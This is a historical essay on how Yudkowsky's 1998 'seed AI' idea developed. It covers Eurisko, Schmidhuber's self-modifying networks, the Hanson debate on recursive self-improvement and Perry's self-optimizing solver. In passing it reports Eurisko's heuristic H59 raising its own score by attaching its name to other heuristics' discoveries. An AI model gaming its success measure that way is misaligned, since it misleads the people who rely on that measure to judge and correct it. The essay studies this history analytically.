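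He gave every connection an address in binary digits. One group of output units picks an address, and a special input unit then receives the weight stored there. Another group picks an address to change, and one further unit determines by how much. For 1,000 connections, each group needs ten units, since ten binary digits are enough to distinguish them. Other input units tell the network how large its errors are. The rule for changing the weight *w* of a connection is

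w(t+1) = w(t) + Δ(t) · g(distance<sup>2</sup>)

Here Δ is the size of the change, and *distance* is how far the chosen address is from the connection's own. The function *g* is close to 1 when the addresses match and close to 0 otherwise, so the network changes one weight at a time. The connections that read and change weights have addresses too, so the network can also change how it modifies itself.

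The network starts with random weights, so at first it makes no sensible use of these abilities. Schmidhuber derived a training procedure that runs the network through a sequence of examples, calculates how a slight change in each starting weight would have affected the total error, and adjusts the starting weights accordingly. He made *g* a smooth function to make this calculation possible.

So part of the learning remains fixed. Within a sequence the network can change its weights in any way, but between sequences a conventional external procedure improves its initial weights. The arrangement of units and the measure of error also stay the same. Fixing the measure has the advantage that the network cannot improve its score by changing how the score is calculated, as H59 had done in Eurisko by adding its name to other heuristics' discoveries. But the network still falls short of a seed AI,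 which is supposed to redesign its architecture. It also has no information about what a particular weight is for, only the weight's value and the resulting errors. It has the access that Smith's programs had, plus a measure of success.

Schmidhuber reported no experiment in the paper and called the network a "thought experiment". He proved that such a network could, in principle, contain any learning procedure that fits within its time and storage. He did not show that training would find a good one, and he expected that the network could easily get stuck at a mediocre solution that no small change improves. Training also takes a lot of computation, on the order of *n*<sup>2</sup> log *n* operations per time step for a network with *n* connections, or about ten million for only 1,000 connections. Three decades later, Schmidhuber and three colleagues returned to the idea in *A Modern Self-Referential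 Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) and found that there had been few if any practical studies of such networks.

From 1994 Schmidhuber also worked on systems that learn from rewards and change their own rules for choosing actions. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* describes his "incremental self-improvement paradigm", in which a system could develop its own search strategies instead of relying on random mutation. The system undoes any change to itself that is not followed by a lasting increase in its rate of reward. This gives the system a test for self-modifications, which Smith's language and the 1993 network that could edit its own weights both lacked. But the test can only reject bad changes after the system has tried them, so the system still has to come up with good ones.

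### What could have reached Yudkowsky

In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that if AI depended on a few big insights, he should be able to write them on one page. Yudkowsky answered with five, which included neural networks, the analogy-making program Copycat, and Eurisko. He summed up Eurisko's insight as using general heuristics to improve heuristics. He did not mention Smith, Solomonoff or Schmidhuber in the list or in the argument about self-enhancement in *Singularity Analysis*. All three are therefore precedents for the seed AI of 1998. A mention in one of his texts from 2000 to 2002 would come too late to make them sources for the original version.

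Yudkowsky's ideas resemble Schmidhuber's because both men started from Eurisko, but they went in different directions. In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky wanted to use evolution only for small processes inside an AI, because he thought people would have the computing power to build one seed AI long before they could run a thousand and let them compete.

It is harder to tell whether Solomonoff's idea influenced Yudkowsky. *Singularity Analysis* says that, depending on whom you ask, an AI's growth might go on forever, die out far above human level, or reach infinity "after finite time". Yudkowsky had evidently come across the last possibility somewhere, and his half-serious argument about AIs doing research on ever faster computers works in almost the same way as Solomonoff's equations. But anyone who knows that computing power doubles regularly, and imagines computers taking over the research,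 can reach that result without reading Solomonoff's 1985 paper.

K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book about nanotechnology, is a more likely influence. In a chapter on thinking machines, Drexler distinguished social AI, which would deal with people, from technical AI, which would deal with the physical world and automate engineering. He cited Eurisko as a program that could already design things. He expected better design systems to speed up the development of computers and of AI itself, so that each generation would help to produce the next. Drexler was describing engineering tools more than a program that rewrites its own code, but the chapter covers both Eurisko and AI that designs better AI. Nanotechnology is also one of the two stopping points in Yudkowsky's 1999 definition of seed AI.

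The best direct evidence that Yudkowsky first learned of Eurisko from this book comes from another member of the Extropians list. On 10 March 2001 Fehlinger (2001), in *Eurisko and Paranoia TV*, wrote that Yudkowsky had "apparently" learned of the program from Drexler, and referred readers to a footnote on Eurisko in *The Plan to Singularity*. The writer Damien Broderick doubted this, pointing out that Lenat's early work is also mentioned in Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which Yudkowsky thought every human should read. The next day Fehlinger conceded that the remark might have been impertinent and admitted having read neither book.

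Broderick's alternative is not very strong. Hofstadter's book came out in 1979, two years before Eurisko won its first Traveller tournament, and Broderick says the book does not use the name Eurisko. It could have made Yudkowsky curious about Lenat, but he would have had to learn about Eurisko's successes elsewhere.

Yudkowsky's messages suggest that he could have learned of Eurisko from several sources. In December 1996 he wrote that one could read about Eurisko in practically any popular account of AI, but that he had not been able to find any of the internal details. Johnson had published one such account two years before Drexler's book. In *EURISKO article obtained*, posted in December 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) said that he had been looking for Lenat's article on AM and Eurisko since he was about fourteen, which would have been in 1993 or 1994. So he knew of the program well before he wrote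 about seed AI. Drexler's book was already out when he began looking and is a plausible source, but neither message shows that he learned of Eurisko from it.

In the 1999 message, Yudkowsky called Eurisko the "current record holder in seed AI", although he had until then relied on "secondhand accounts" of how it worked. He had just obtained the article *The Nature of Heuristics*, and the next day he told the list that he still did not have Lenat's 1983 article. He had therefore written the first version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" knowing Eurisko mainly from other people's writing.

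## The first "Coding a Transhuman AI", 1996 to 1998

Yudkowsky's first argument for runaway progress concerned only how fast computers run, not programs that rewrite themselves. It opens "Staring into the Singularity", a page he announced in November 1996. He revised the page over the years, so the original wording is uncertain, but Papworth (2005) copied the opening into a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*.

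### Faster computers, same programs

Yudkowsky described this argument again in his letter of March 2000. In it, AIs design the computers they run on, and each doubling of speed takes two years as the AIs experience them. In calendar time the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, so infinitely many fit into four years. His estimates of computing speed and of the brain's processing power gave a date of 2021.

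The argument includes feedback without seed AI, because the AIs design better chips but never change their own programs. After twenty doublings they would run a million times faster and still think in the same way.

It also assumes that making a better chip takes only thought. Suppose each doubling of speed takes two subjective years of thinking, plus three months to build and test the chips no matter how fast the designers think. The doublings then take 27 months, 15, 9, 6 and so on. They never take less than three months, so speed never becomes infinite, although a doubling every three months or so would still be astonishing.

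Yudkowsky soon stopped relying on arguments of this kind. In September 1998 he called the argument from Moore's Law (the regular doubling of what fits on a chip) "specious", unless the person making it was a computing researcher who could describe exactly how to reach a given level. Ten years later, his *Sustained Strong Recursion* considers what would happen if the computers on the desks of Intel's engineers suddenly became ten years older or ten years newer. He guessed that a doubling would take nineteen months with the older computers and seventeen with the newer ones, instead of eighteen, because computing power was not what held the engineers back. This suggests that the history of chips is a poor guide to what AIs would achieve as engineers, since human engineers never got faster along with their computers. It does not refute the 1996 argument, in which the engineers themselves speed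 up.

### More's doubt

The 1998 text grew out of an online colloquium on Vinge's Singularity, to which both Yudkowsky and Max More contributed. More accepted that people could easily speed up a human-level AI, but doubted that it would quickly become much more intelligent. He argued that human-level minds already exist in large numbers, and the cognitive scientists among them have not yet found a way to reach a higher level. He thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

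In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky recalled trying to answer More by listing the properties of a seed AI that affected the question. At about three in the morning he realized that the list should be its own page, which became "Coding a Transhuman AI". His announcement was a little unfair to More. It said that More disputed that human-level AI implies transhuman AI, but More had questioned only whether transhuman AI would follow immediately.

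### What remains of the text

A complete copy of the 1998 version is hard to find because the version Yudkowsky announced in May 2000 replaced it. Readers have to piece the original together from its table of contents, a few quotations, and *Singularity Analysis*, which Yudkowsky presented as "a few conclusions" from the longer work.

The table of contents lists only the sections Yudkowsky had finished, but these cover most of a design for a mind. They deal with self-enhancement, symbols and memory, adaptive code, self-awareness and will, causality and goals, and "RNUI", named for representing, noticing, understanding and inventing. Yudkowsky then introduced the AI, worked through a sample thought, and discussed "self-swallowing compilers", presumably compilers that run on their own code. The last entry, "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", rejects the fixed rules that control the robots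 in Isaac Asimov's stories. An alternative title for the document, "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps", uses Vinge's word for a vastly superhuman mind.

Two of the sections are about "domdules", or domain modules, each of which handles one kind of subject, much as the visual cortex handles sight. A passage about David Marr's work survives because a member of the Extropians list quoted it in June 1999. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that Marr had explained how a computer could turn a flat image into a three-dimensional model. Marr put layers between the two, each extracting somewhat higher-level features from the one below. He called the result a "2½-D" world, and some of the algorithms later turned out to correspond to what neurons do. Yudkowsky replied to the quotation that Marr had invented domdules before him, but that an AI needed "2.5D code" more than vision.

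*Singularity Analysis* compares a "codic cortex" to the visual cortex, which lets people turn an object round in their heads. Programmers have no such help with code. An AI with a codic cortex would perceive code directly, both while writing it and while running it, and would not need a programming language, just as people don't need conscious geometry to see a chair. This is the closest the surviving material comes to explaining how a seed AI would understand its own source code. It describes the ability Yudkowsky wanted more than how to program it, though the lost sections may have gone further.

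He used the same idea to answer More. A computer can combine human thought with very fast simple procedures, an ability he called the AI Advantage. His example was a merger of the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten him in 1997. The combined player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, and "blink out for a fraction of a second" while the machine examined a million moves. With closer integration, Kasparov would see the dozen most plausible positions five moves ahead. So an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond the human level, and the gap More asked about would not exist.

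That works only if "human-level" means having every human ability. An AI might also reach human-level results with some human abilities and great speed. Yudkowsky conceded that such an AI could stay at the human level for years if it had no spare computing power and was no more efficient than its creators, though he thought ten years was the upper limit. On this reading he was not far from More, who had also allowed that the wait might last years.

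### Intelligence, efficiency and power

*Singularity Analysis* relates an AI's power, efficiency, and intelligence. Power is raw computing power, and efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets out of a given amount of power. In a message of 24 September 1998, Yudkowsky admitted that intelligence was not well defined at all. He suggested concentrating on the intelligence needed to write code, which one could measure with particular programming tasks. Efficiency, which he now called optimization, was easier to define. One mind is better optimized than another if it finds the same solution in the same time with half the processing power or memory.

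All the growth in the 1996 argument comes from power, but in the 1998 model Yudkowsky mostly held power constant, because hardware improves only over months and even the whole Internet has a finite amount of hardware. Growth therefore has to come from the other two quantities. A more intelligent AI is better at optimizing its code, and the optimized code produces more intelligence from the same hardware, which the AI can use to optimize again.

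Whether self-improvement continues depends on how much intelligence raises efficiency and how much efficiency raises intelligence, which Yudkowsky treated informally. If *i* is intelligence and *e* is efficiency, a small gain in intelligence raises efficiency by de/di times that gain. At fixed power, the extra efficiency then raises intelligence by di/de times the gain in efficiency. Multiplying the two factors gives *r*, the ratio of each gain in intelligence to the one before. The factors are not reciprocals, because the first describes how well the AI optimizes and the second describes how much the optimization adds to its intelligence. Yudkowsky concentrated on de/di and said that the AI has bottlenecked when this slope is close to zero.

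As an example with invented numbers, suppose the first gain is 10 points of intelligence. If each later gain is half the one before, the total approaches 20, and the AI has practically stalled after ten rounds. If each is 1.1 times the one before, the total after ten rounds is about 159, the tenth gain is nearly 24, and growth continues. In the message of 24 September, Yudkowsky called a small total a bottleneck and a large one a breakthrough.

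The ratio would change as the AI changed. At the Transcend Point it becomes high enough for each gain to produce an equal or greater one, "or at any rate an increment that sustains the reaction". The last clause allows for shrinking gains, which can still add up without limit, though sometimes very slowly. If the *n*th gain is 10/*n*, the gains are 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on, and their total takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach 100. Growth in the model is also per round, not per day, so even a constant ratio of 1.1 would give slow growth if every round took a year.

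Yudkowsky put a second threshold, the Singularity Point, above the first. At this point the AI is intelligent enough to increase its own power, for instance by designing better circuits or working out how proteins fold, which he expected to lead to nanotechnology. Each gain in intelligence then raises both efficiency and power. The 1996 argument had started at roughly this stage, with AIs already able to design their own chips, and in 1998 Yudkowsky was trying to explain how an AI could get that far.

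He thought the initial amount of computing power might matter as much as the design. A Power might be able to write a program that set off a Singularity on a Mac Plus, a small desktop computer from 1986, but a human or seed AI probably could not. With too little computing power, an AI could stall almost anywhere. It might get past some bottlenecks by searching ten times as long, which has much the same effect as having ten times the power, but searching longer would not necessarily get it past a bottleneck caused by its architecture.

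A badly written seed AI might therefore make the largest jump. Suppose the first crude version needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. If it then learns to use that power as efficiently as a brain does, its old intelligence takes up only 1 per cent of its hardware, and the rest is free for new abilities. A well-written program running on a tenth of a brain's power has no such reserve. This is one of the better arguments in the essay for a sharp rise, because the jump needs a large amount of waste and an AI that can eliminate it, rather than an endless series of improvements.

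### The bottleneck at architecture

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to stall more than once, and he thought the main obstacle would be designing program architecture. Since an AI would need this skill to give itself new abilities, he guessed that architecture was the Transcend Point.

Yudkowsky's historical evidence was Eurisko, which relied on Lenat to supply the basic concepts of each new field. He called this a precedent for a bottleneck at architecture. Eurisko does show that a program can improve its own heuristics and still depend on a person for new domains, but it does not show that the missing ability is architectural design. Yudkowsky separated the two claims in a message of 8 September, guessing first, like Lenat, that the key was adding new domains, and then that architecture was the key to adding them.

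Eurisko's failed attempts to redesign its own main loop would have suited the argument better, but Lenat reported them in the 1983 article, which Yudkowsky had not yet obtained.

Yudkowsky's boldest claim was that architecture is the last bottleneck, after which the AI "will go all the way". He wrote that he attached no great force to the claim and that "it's just a guess". Eurisko provides no evidence about what happens after the bottleneck, because it never got past it. Even so, Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that he would have given a 5 per cent chance of a Singularity when Lenat ran Eurisko.

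According to *Singularity Analysis*, the AI would probably break through while it was still below human level and pass that level rapidly. Its intelligence would keep rising until it was sufficient to develop something like nanotechnology. The low starting point was therefore already part of the idea in 1998, though Yudkowsky stated it more directly in *The Plan to Singularity*.

Yudkowsky had himself given a reason to expect an AI to stall at the human level. In 1996 he proposed Algernon's Law, which holds that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. If there were an easy way to make people more intelligent without a drawback, evolution would probably have found it already. That suggests further gains beyond the human level are hard, and they might be hard for AIs too.

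Yudkowsky replied that brains do not redesign themselves, and that extra neurons need feeding. The brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so brains may have stopped growing because more neurons would need too much energy, not because they would be useless. A computer doesn't have to find its own food. The energy argument is a good one, but it doesn't show how much extra neurons would help. Yudkowsky thought they would help a great deal, based on evidence he had "personally witnessed" but admitted was difficult to prove.

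### Hanson's objections

On the evening of 7 September, Yudkowsky posted long extracts from the essay to the Extropians list. Hanson replied the next day and began by asking where Yudkowsky's conclusions came from, if not from other cases in which intelligence had grown. People had been improving themselves for a very long time, and Hanson thought their experience was highly relevant.

Hanson drew three lessons from it. First, smarter people find any given improvement easier to make, but they have usually made the easy and valuable ones already. Second, growth is social, with a whole world economy improving together rather than one creature improving itself. Third, large, easy gains are very rare, so most growth comes from many small ones. Hanson asked why an isolated seed AI should find "a very long stream" of large, easy gains in its own design when nothing else ever had.

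Yudkowsky answered about an hour later. Evolution shaped human intelligence, he wrote, so human history is a case of "A" being optimized by "B", while a seed AI would be "C" being optimized by "C". Even if people took control of their own genes, there would still be two systems, each changing the other indirectly. He thought analogies with nature were useless because nothing in nature enhances itself the way a seed AI would.

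He was right that evolution did not become a better designer by producing cleverer apes, whereas a seed AI that becomes cleverer is a cleverer designer of its next version. This difference weakens any direct inference from the slow growth of human intelligence, but it does not answer Hanson's first objection, which applies even when a system optimizes itself.

Yudkowsky also disputed that gains come gradually. He thought evolution and AI research both showed long periods of stability followed by sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, and that a seed AI, which also has positive feedback, should progress even more unevenly. Hanson (1998) replied in *Singularity* that this was an analogy after all. Breakthroughs in human history had raised the rate of growth but had not produced sudden jumps in level. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did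 not increase a hundredfold in a few years. History might support faster growth in the future, but was far from supporting "AI gods in a few weeks".

In the same message, Hanson also said that cultures do enhance themselves, since adults can decide to change what they teach the young. He added that Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big wins and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge, and had started Cyc for that reason.

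"Lenat's wrong," Yudkowsky wrote back. He said Cyc had failed all its major goals, and Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many small ones. This is not a very good answer, because even if Cyc had failed completely, that would show only that one way of collecting small pieces of knowledge did not work. Lenat also knew much more than Yudkowsky did about why Eurisko had stalled.

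His answer on culture was better, though indirect. He argued that evolution had raised human intelligence, which had then raised culture and population, but intelligence had not raised itself. He expressed the difference as an equation, *y*′ = *P*(*y*), in which the rate of progress depends on the level already reached rather than on an outside process such as evolution. He immediately added that he would bet all his worldly possessions that a real AI would not follow it. He meant the equation only to show what was wrong with other people's analogies.

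### Whether any evidence could count

On 17 September, Hanson asked Yudkowsky which other kinds of growth he would accept as relevant, listing examples from the biosphere to the record of particular learning programs. He also asked what could support the theory if none of them counted.

Yudkowsky accepted none of these. He wrote that he had designed an AI and did not need to reason from analogies. He considered his theory advanced enough to disprove other people's accounts but not to prove his own. He could state the hypothesis briefly, but the reasons for believing it were, in his words, "accessible only through technical knowledge".

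This is the weakest part of his case. By excluding the record of learning programs, he also excluded Eurisko, his precedent for the architectural bottleneck. He could have kept it by allowing that some cases are more relevant than others. A program that changes its own heuristics is surely more relevant than the growth of cities. But then he would also have had to accept that the stalling of AM and Eurisko was evidence for Hanson's side.

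In the same message, Yudkowsky disputed Hanson's description of him as the only person on the list willing to defend explosive growth. He objected that many people elsewhere agreed with him, and named Moravec and Drexler. He also said that he was taking Drexler's word for how much computing power nanotechnology would allow. So by 1998 Drexler was a documented source for the hardware side of the argument, whether or not Yudkowsky had first read about Eurisko in Drexler's book.

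### Lists of ideas and rungs of a ladder

Hanson eventually put his first objection in a form that Yudkowsky welcomed as "the kind of argument I wanted to hear". In this argument, an AI has a list of ideas for improving itself, and each idea either fails or makes it 10 per cent better. As it improves, it can test and carry out ideas faster. But it tries the most promising ones first, so it must test more and more ideas to find the next one that works. If, for example, each success makes it 10 per cent faster but the next success takes 20 per cent more work, then after ten successes it works 2.6 times as fast but has 6.2 times as much to do. The next improvement therefore takes about 2.4 times as long as the first.

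In his reply of 27 September, Yudkowsky agreed that this is what happens at any one level of intelligence, with a spurt of ideas and then a levelling off, "just like AM and EURISKO". He was interested in whether the spurt would carry the AI to a new level. He compared the AI to someone climbing a ladder on which each rung makes the climber's arms longer. The climber keeps going until the next rung is out of reach, then hangs there until a person gives a push. In practice, programmers would run an AI and either see it exhaust its potential within hours or find that doing so would take centuries. They would then add abilities and run it again.

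Hanson answered that programmers also have a list of ideas for new architectures, and that they too try the best ones first. Yudkowsky (1998) explained in a reply, which he forwarded to the mailing list on 1 October as *Fwd: AI big wins*, that he meant the levels through which the AI pushes itself. He argued that each jump in intelligence lets the AI draw up a new list, and that if it cannot, the jump was too small and the AI has bottlenecked.

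This is Yudkowsky's best reply in the exchange, because it explains why an improving AI might not run out of ideas the way a fixed program does. Samuel's checkers player exhausted the features that Samuel had listed and could not extend the list. But an AI that writes a new list also needs the ideas on it to be good enough to help it write the next one, and Hanson could ask again whether the best lists come first. Neither of them could check, because they had no program that had improved itself through several such steps unaided.

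Yudkowsky replied to the objection that growth is social by saying that a society progresses steadily because its members differ. Physics has many competent researchers and an occasional genius, so no bottleneck lasts forever and no breakthrough continues for long. If all physicists had exactly the same ability, they would not discover Newtonian gravitation until all of them were Newtons, and they would then remain Newtons until all of them became Einsteins. He argued that an AI is more like a single person and would progress in the same jerky way, though he admitted that its intelligence might not be so uniform. The comparison gives a reason to expect uneven progress, but it does not answer Hanson's other question of how one AI working alone could keep up with an entire economy.

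Yudkowsky at one point suspected that Hanson was criticizing a 200-kilobyte text based only on short messages, and asked how much of it he had read. Hanson replied, "All of it." Hanson also tried to turn the model into equations, with separate rates for how fast the AI could improve its power, optimization and intelligence, each depending on the current level of all three. Yudkowsky (1998) accepted the translation in another message forwarded on 1 October, also headed *Fwd: AI big wins*, and wrote that the AI bottlenecks when all three rates are zero. He expected an AI with 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, human-level optimization and the ability to design architectures to stop improving only when it could develop nanotechnology.

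Hanson still wanted to know why a sharp jump was plausible and not just possible. Yudkowsky answered that for any reasonable function *f*, the equation *y*′ = *f*(*y*) gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp". He modeled technology with constant intelligence as *t*′ = *t*, which gives exponential growth. If intelligence rises with technology, he thought a more realistic equation was *t*′ = e<sup>t</sup>, whose solution reaches infinity in a finite time.

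Both solutions are correct, but the general claim is not. If *y*′ = 1/*y*, then *y* grows like the square root of time. It has no upper limit, but it rises more and more slowly. This function is reasonable, and it describes an AI whose improvements get harder to find faster than it gets better at finding them. Hanson had raised this possibility in his first message, and Yudkowsky could use his equation to exclude it only if he already knew what *f* was.

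## Revising seed AI after programs that stalled, 1999 to 2007

When Yudkowsky and Hanson argued in 1998, neither could point to a program that had tried to improve itself over several rounds without help, but R. Michael Perry had written one for his doctorate in computer science at the University of Colorado. It had stalled by 1984. His thesis, *Toward Self-Optimization of Machine Intelligence*, sold perhaps ten copies, one of them to General Motors. Perry found little demand for such work and went to Alcor, an organization that freezes people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. In 1999 he told the story in Alcor's magazine, *Cryonics*.

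### A solver that worked on itself

In about 1965, while in high school, Perry had the idea that if a computer could work on general problems, someone could set it the problem of improving its own intelligence. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, so the gains would compound. He did not know that Minsky was thinking along the same lines, and he read Minsky's prediction only in the 1980s, in a 1968 version that included a warning of "a spiral of acceleration". Perry was recalling this more than thirty years later, but if his memory is right, a teenager reached the central idea of recursive self-improvement independently, and Yudkowsky could have done so too.

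Perry realized that generality alone is easy to get. A program that prints random text and checks whether each piece is a valid proof will eventually prove any theorem that has a proof, but it would take far too long. He therefore concentrated on speed. He also wanted problems that allow partial success, because a program that fails to prove a theorem may produce nothing useful.

Each of his problems had four parts: a starting object, which he called the "seed"; a program that offered ways of altering it; a program that put the results into finished form; and a program that scored them between 0 and 1. In a travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, the object is a list of cities, and shorter routes score higher. The solver repeatedly chose from menus of possible changes. A smarter solver would choose better and reach a short route sooner.

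Each solver was a piece of Lisp code, so one solver could work on another. Perry gave each solver an "IQ", its average score on a set of computer-generated test problems. He had a solver search for a version of itself with a higher IQ, then had the improved version do the same. The main run took about 90 minutes on a VAX 11-780, a computer of the late 1970s. The new version had a different mix of heuristics and a higher score but was otherwise unremarkable. After two or three rounds, the latest solver could not improve itself further in the time allowed.

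Perry also tried an improved solver on a travelling salesman problem that was not part of the IQ test. It usually found a shorter route than the original solver in the same number of steps. But steps could take different amounts of time, and when he compared the solvers by machine time, the improved one was clearly better only if both began with a crude method. The improvement carried over to a new problem, but the extra computing seems to have offset much of the benefit.

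The shared word "seed" is probably a coincidence. Perry used it for the starting point of any problem, such as a first guess at a route, which is a much less specific meaning than in "seed AI". Yudkowsky had also published his term a year before Perry's article appeared, and his comments on the program relied on someone else's summary.

### Finney's two explanations

The programmer Hal Finney, a member of the Extropians list, wrote the summary. In *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, Finney (1999) called the copy that made the changes the doctor and the copy that received them the patient. The doctor altered the patient, tested its IQ, and used the result to decide what to alter next. After a while the improved patient took over as doctor. Finney warned against concluding from one small program that self-improvement could never work, since Perry's program had few tricks and started out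 quite stupid. But he thought it had failed in ways that could also affect more ambitious programs.

His first explanation was that the program had reached a local optimum, where a solver stops because no change within its reach raises its score, although a very different solver might score far higher. People can easily see what Perry's program was missing. Finney pointed out that nobody could see what a mind at or above human intelligence was missing, and he suspected that people were as limited, in the grand scheme of things, as Perry's little Lisp programs.

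Perry's account suggests that the program was not permanently stuck. It stopped within an allotted time, and he had shown that his solvers would approach the best possible intelligence if they had unlimited time for testing. That guarantee has little practical value, for much the same reason as the program that proves theorems by printing random text.

Finney also suggested that each improvement made the program more complicated and therefore harder to improve. He borrowed the idea of gain from physics, where it is the ratio of a system's output to its input, and defined an "intelligence gain":

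gain = percentage increase in intelligence / percentage increase in complexity

If a change makes the program 50 per cent smarter and 25 per cent more complicated, the gain is 50/25, or 2. After five such changes the program is 7.6 times as smart but only 3.1 times as complicated, so it is getting better at understanding itself. If the percentage increase in complexity is always twice the percentage increase in intelligence, the gain is 0.5. Five changes that each make the program 20 per cent smarter and 40 per cent more complicated leave it 2.5 times as smart but 5.4 times as complicated, so it is further from understanding itself than when it began. Finney added that the gain might vary as the program grew, and that a stretch well below 1 could stop progress or make it very slow.

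Finney's argument resembles Hanson's argument about a list of ideas, in which the work also grows faster than the ability to do it. Hanson thought the work gets harder because good ideas run out, while Finney thought it gets harder because the program itself becomes more complex. An AI could in principle have either problem without the other.

Finney's ratio assumes that a program twice as complicated is twice as hard to improve, but that depends on how the program is organized. Lenat divided Eurisko's heuristics into dozens of small slots, which gave the program more parts but made it much easier to change. Some changes also make a program smarter and simpler at once, and the ratio has no useful meaning for them. Perry did not report that his solvers had become more complicated. The best evidence for Finney is the travelling salesman test, in which the smarter solver apparently needed more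 time for each step.

### Circularity, scalability and generality

Yudkowsky replied that Finney was using very general hypotheses to explain the failure of what was probably a simple program. He nicknamed the program Docpat and said it had failed for the same reason as Eurisko. In his view, both had a limited set of heuristics that could make a limited set of improvements. After that, the new heuristics might work faster, but "they can't improve in qualitatively new ways". He then named three things that a seed AI needed to get right.

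Yudkowsky thought Docpat lacked scalability. More speed had changed the kind of thought Deep Blue was capable of, he believed, whereas with Docpat "piling on speed just got you the same results faster". That is too strong, since Perry's solver stopped when its time ran out, and more speed would have let it search further. Perry estimated that the home computer he wrote his article on was about 10,000 times as fast as the VAX, so it could have repeated the 90-minute run in about half a second.

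Still, extra speed may not have helped much. If the solver has ten options at each step and has to try every combination, a computer 10,000 times as fast can look only four steps further ahead, because 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 is 10,000. Perry hoped to try his program on a modern machine, which would have been a fair test of Yudkowsky's claim.

Yudkowsky used "circularity" to mean that the optimizer in Docpat, and even in Eurisko, was too similar to what it optimized, and that both were too simple. Surprisingly, he treated this similarity as a reason for failure, though a year earlier he had told Hanson that a seed AI was special precisely because it would be "C" optimized by "C".

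The two positions are compatible if the AI has many different parts. In Elisson, the AI described in "Coding a Transhuman AI", the whole intelligence would work on a single domdule, one of its modules for a particular subject. If it were improving its module for source code, it could draw on its understanding of causes, goals and similarity, none of which works like the module it is changing. Over time the whole system would improve itself, but at each step the improver would be much richer than the part it was improving. Perry's solver could draw only on another copy of the same few tricks.

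Yudkowsky kept the feedback loop but added a condition he had not made clear in his exchange with Hanson. The contents list of September 1998 already has chapters on domain modules and "domino enhancement", so he did not invent the condition to explain away Perry's failure. But the answer is incomplete, because an AI that can improve every one of its parts may still be unable to improve how they fit together. It cannot work on its whole architecture from outside, as it can with a single module. Yudkowsky had guessed in 1998 that architecture was the hardest step.

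Yudkowsky's third requirement was generality. He argued that general thinking requires a great deal of special-purpose code, because a mind needs enough different intuitions to find an analogy for almost any process it meets. People, for example, apply their sense of cause and effect to both mathematics and car repair, sometimes wrongly. He thought most AI researchers misunderstood generality and looked for one simple method that would apply to everything. By his standard, Perry's solver could accept many kinds of problem but had very few intuitions to apply to them.

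Yudkowsky's shorter answer to the problem of local optima was that a system that cannot recognize it is at one and "think its way out" probably lacks the faculties to understand its own design, let alone improve it. This describes what a successful seed AI would be able to do but doesn't explain how. Recognizing that one is stuck is also easier than finding a way out. Researchers often know that their approach has reached its limit and still take decades to find another.

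### Eurisko as a "transhuman AI"

On 7 September another member of the list, Joseph Sterlynne, asked whether a mind of human intelligence could perceive all of itself. Yudkowsky answered that it would not need to, because it could look at one subsection and modify that. This answers Finney better than Yudkowsky's earlier reply to him did. If an AI changes one part at a time, the difficulty depends mainly on how complicated that part is and how many connections it has to the rest. The difficulty of improving the AI therefore need not grow as fast as the AI itself.

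In the same message he quoted an unpublished work that called Eurisko a "transhuman AI". This was his name for a field of research, not a claim that Eurisko was more intelligent than people. The field differed from earlier AI because its programs had an intelligence complex enough to divide into parts. In most earlier programs, he thought, the central engine was a simple algorithm with a store of knowledge attached. Eurisko's ability to solve problems lay in its heuristics, some general and some specific to one subject, so the program as a whole could work on a single heuristic.

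Yudkowsky offered a rough test for telling knowledge from intelligence in such a program. Data counts as knowledge if the program uses it for comparisons and analogies, and as intelligence if it directs operations on other data. By this test Eurisko's heuristics were intelligence, even though Lenat stored them in the same kind of frame as his facts about spaceships.

In the same passage, he conceded that Eurisko had eventually become sterile because it was still a limited set of similar heuristics changing one another. It had only had "a longer run-up than any other program before or since". This is consistent with the explanation he had given two days earlier for Perry's failure. It also means that his best evidence for his approach was a program that stalled later than the others.

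### Working backwards from the seed

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky tried to plan the whole route from existing software to a seed AI, preferably by 2005 and at the latest by 2010. He worked backward from the seed AI he had described in 1998, asking what technology would have to come just before each step. On 28 April 1999, he wrote in his notes that he might be able to map the full path.

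Yudkowsky drew even more encouragement from Eurisko here than he had on the mailing list. He wrote that Eurisko was the only attempt anyone had made to design an actual mind, and that it "did pretty well". He found this "oddly comforting", since there was "no long history of failure to contend with". He may have been right about attempts to build a complete mind, but Perry had also tried to make a program improve itself repeatedly, and all such programs, including Eurisko, had stalled.

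The plan begins with Flare, a programming language in which people and programs could attach notes to any piece of code, and Aicore, an AI that programmers all over the world would help write. The first version of Aicore would modify itself at least as much as Eurisko had. Lenat had found that Eurisko could usefully change code only where a slot gave some indication of what the code was for. Notes in Flare could supply much more of this information.

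The self-optimizing compiler would come several years later. By then the AI would be able to translate any program into Flare, and from Flare into fast machine code. It could also read all of its own code directly from the computer's memory. Yudkowsky credited the idea of the compiler to Dan Clemmensen, whose views on the Singularity he quotes elsewhere in the plan. Clemmensen is therefore a documented source for this step, but not for seed AI, which Yudkowsky had described first and placed much further along.

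Yudkowsky was clear that a program with complete access to its own code would still not be a seed AI. In the next major version, Aicore Three, the modules would learn to work together without human help, and the AI would understand and improve much of its own code. He expected the result to be a superbly optimized design with perhaps a few new tricks, but not a new kind of design. It would lack what he called a "fundamental spark of creativity". So by this time his plan included a stage at which a self-improving program would probably stall.

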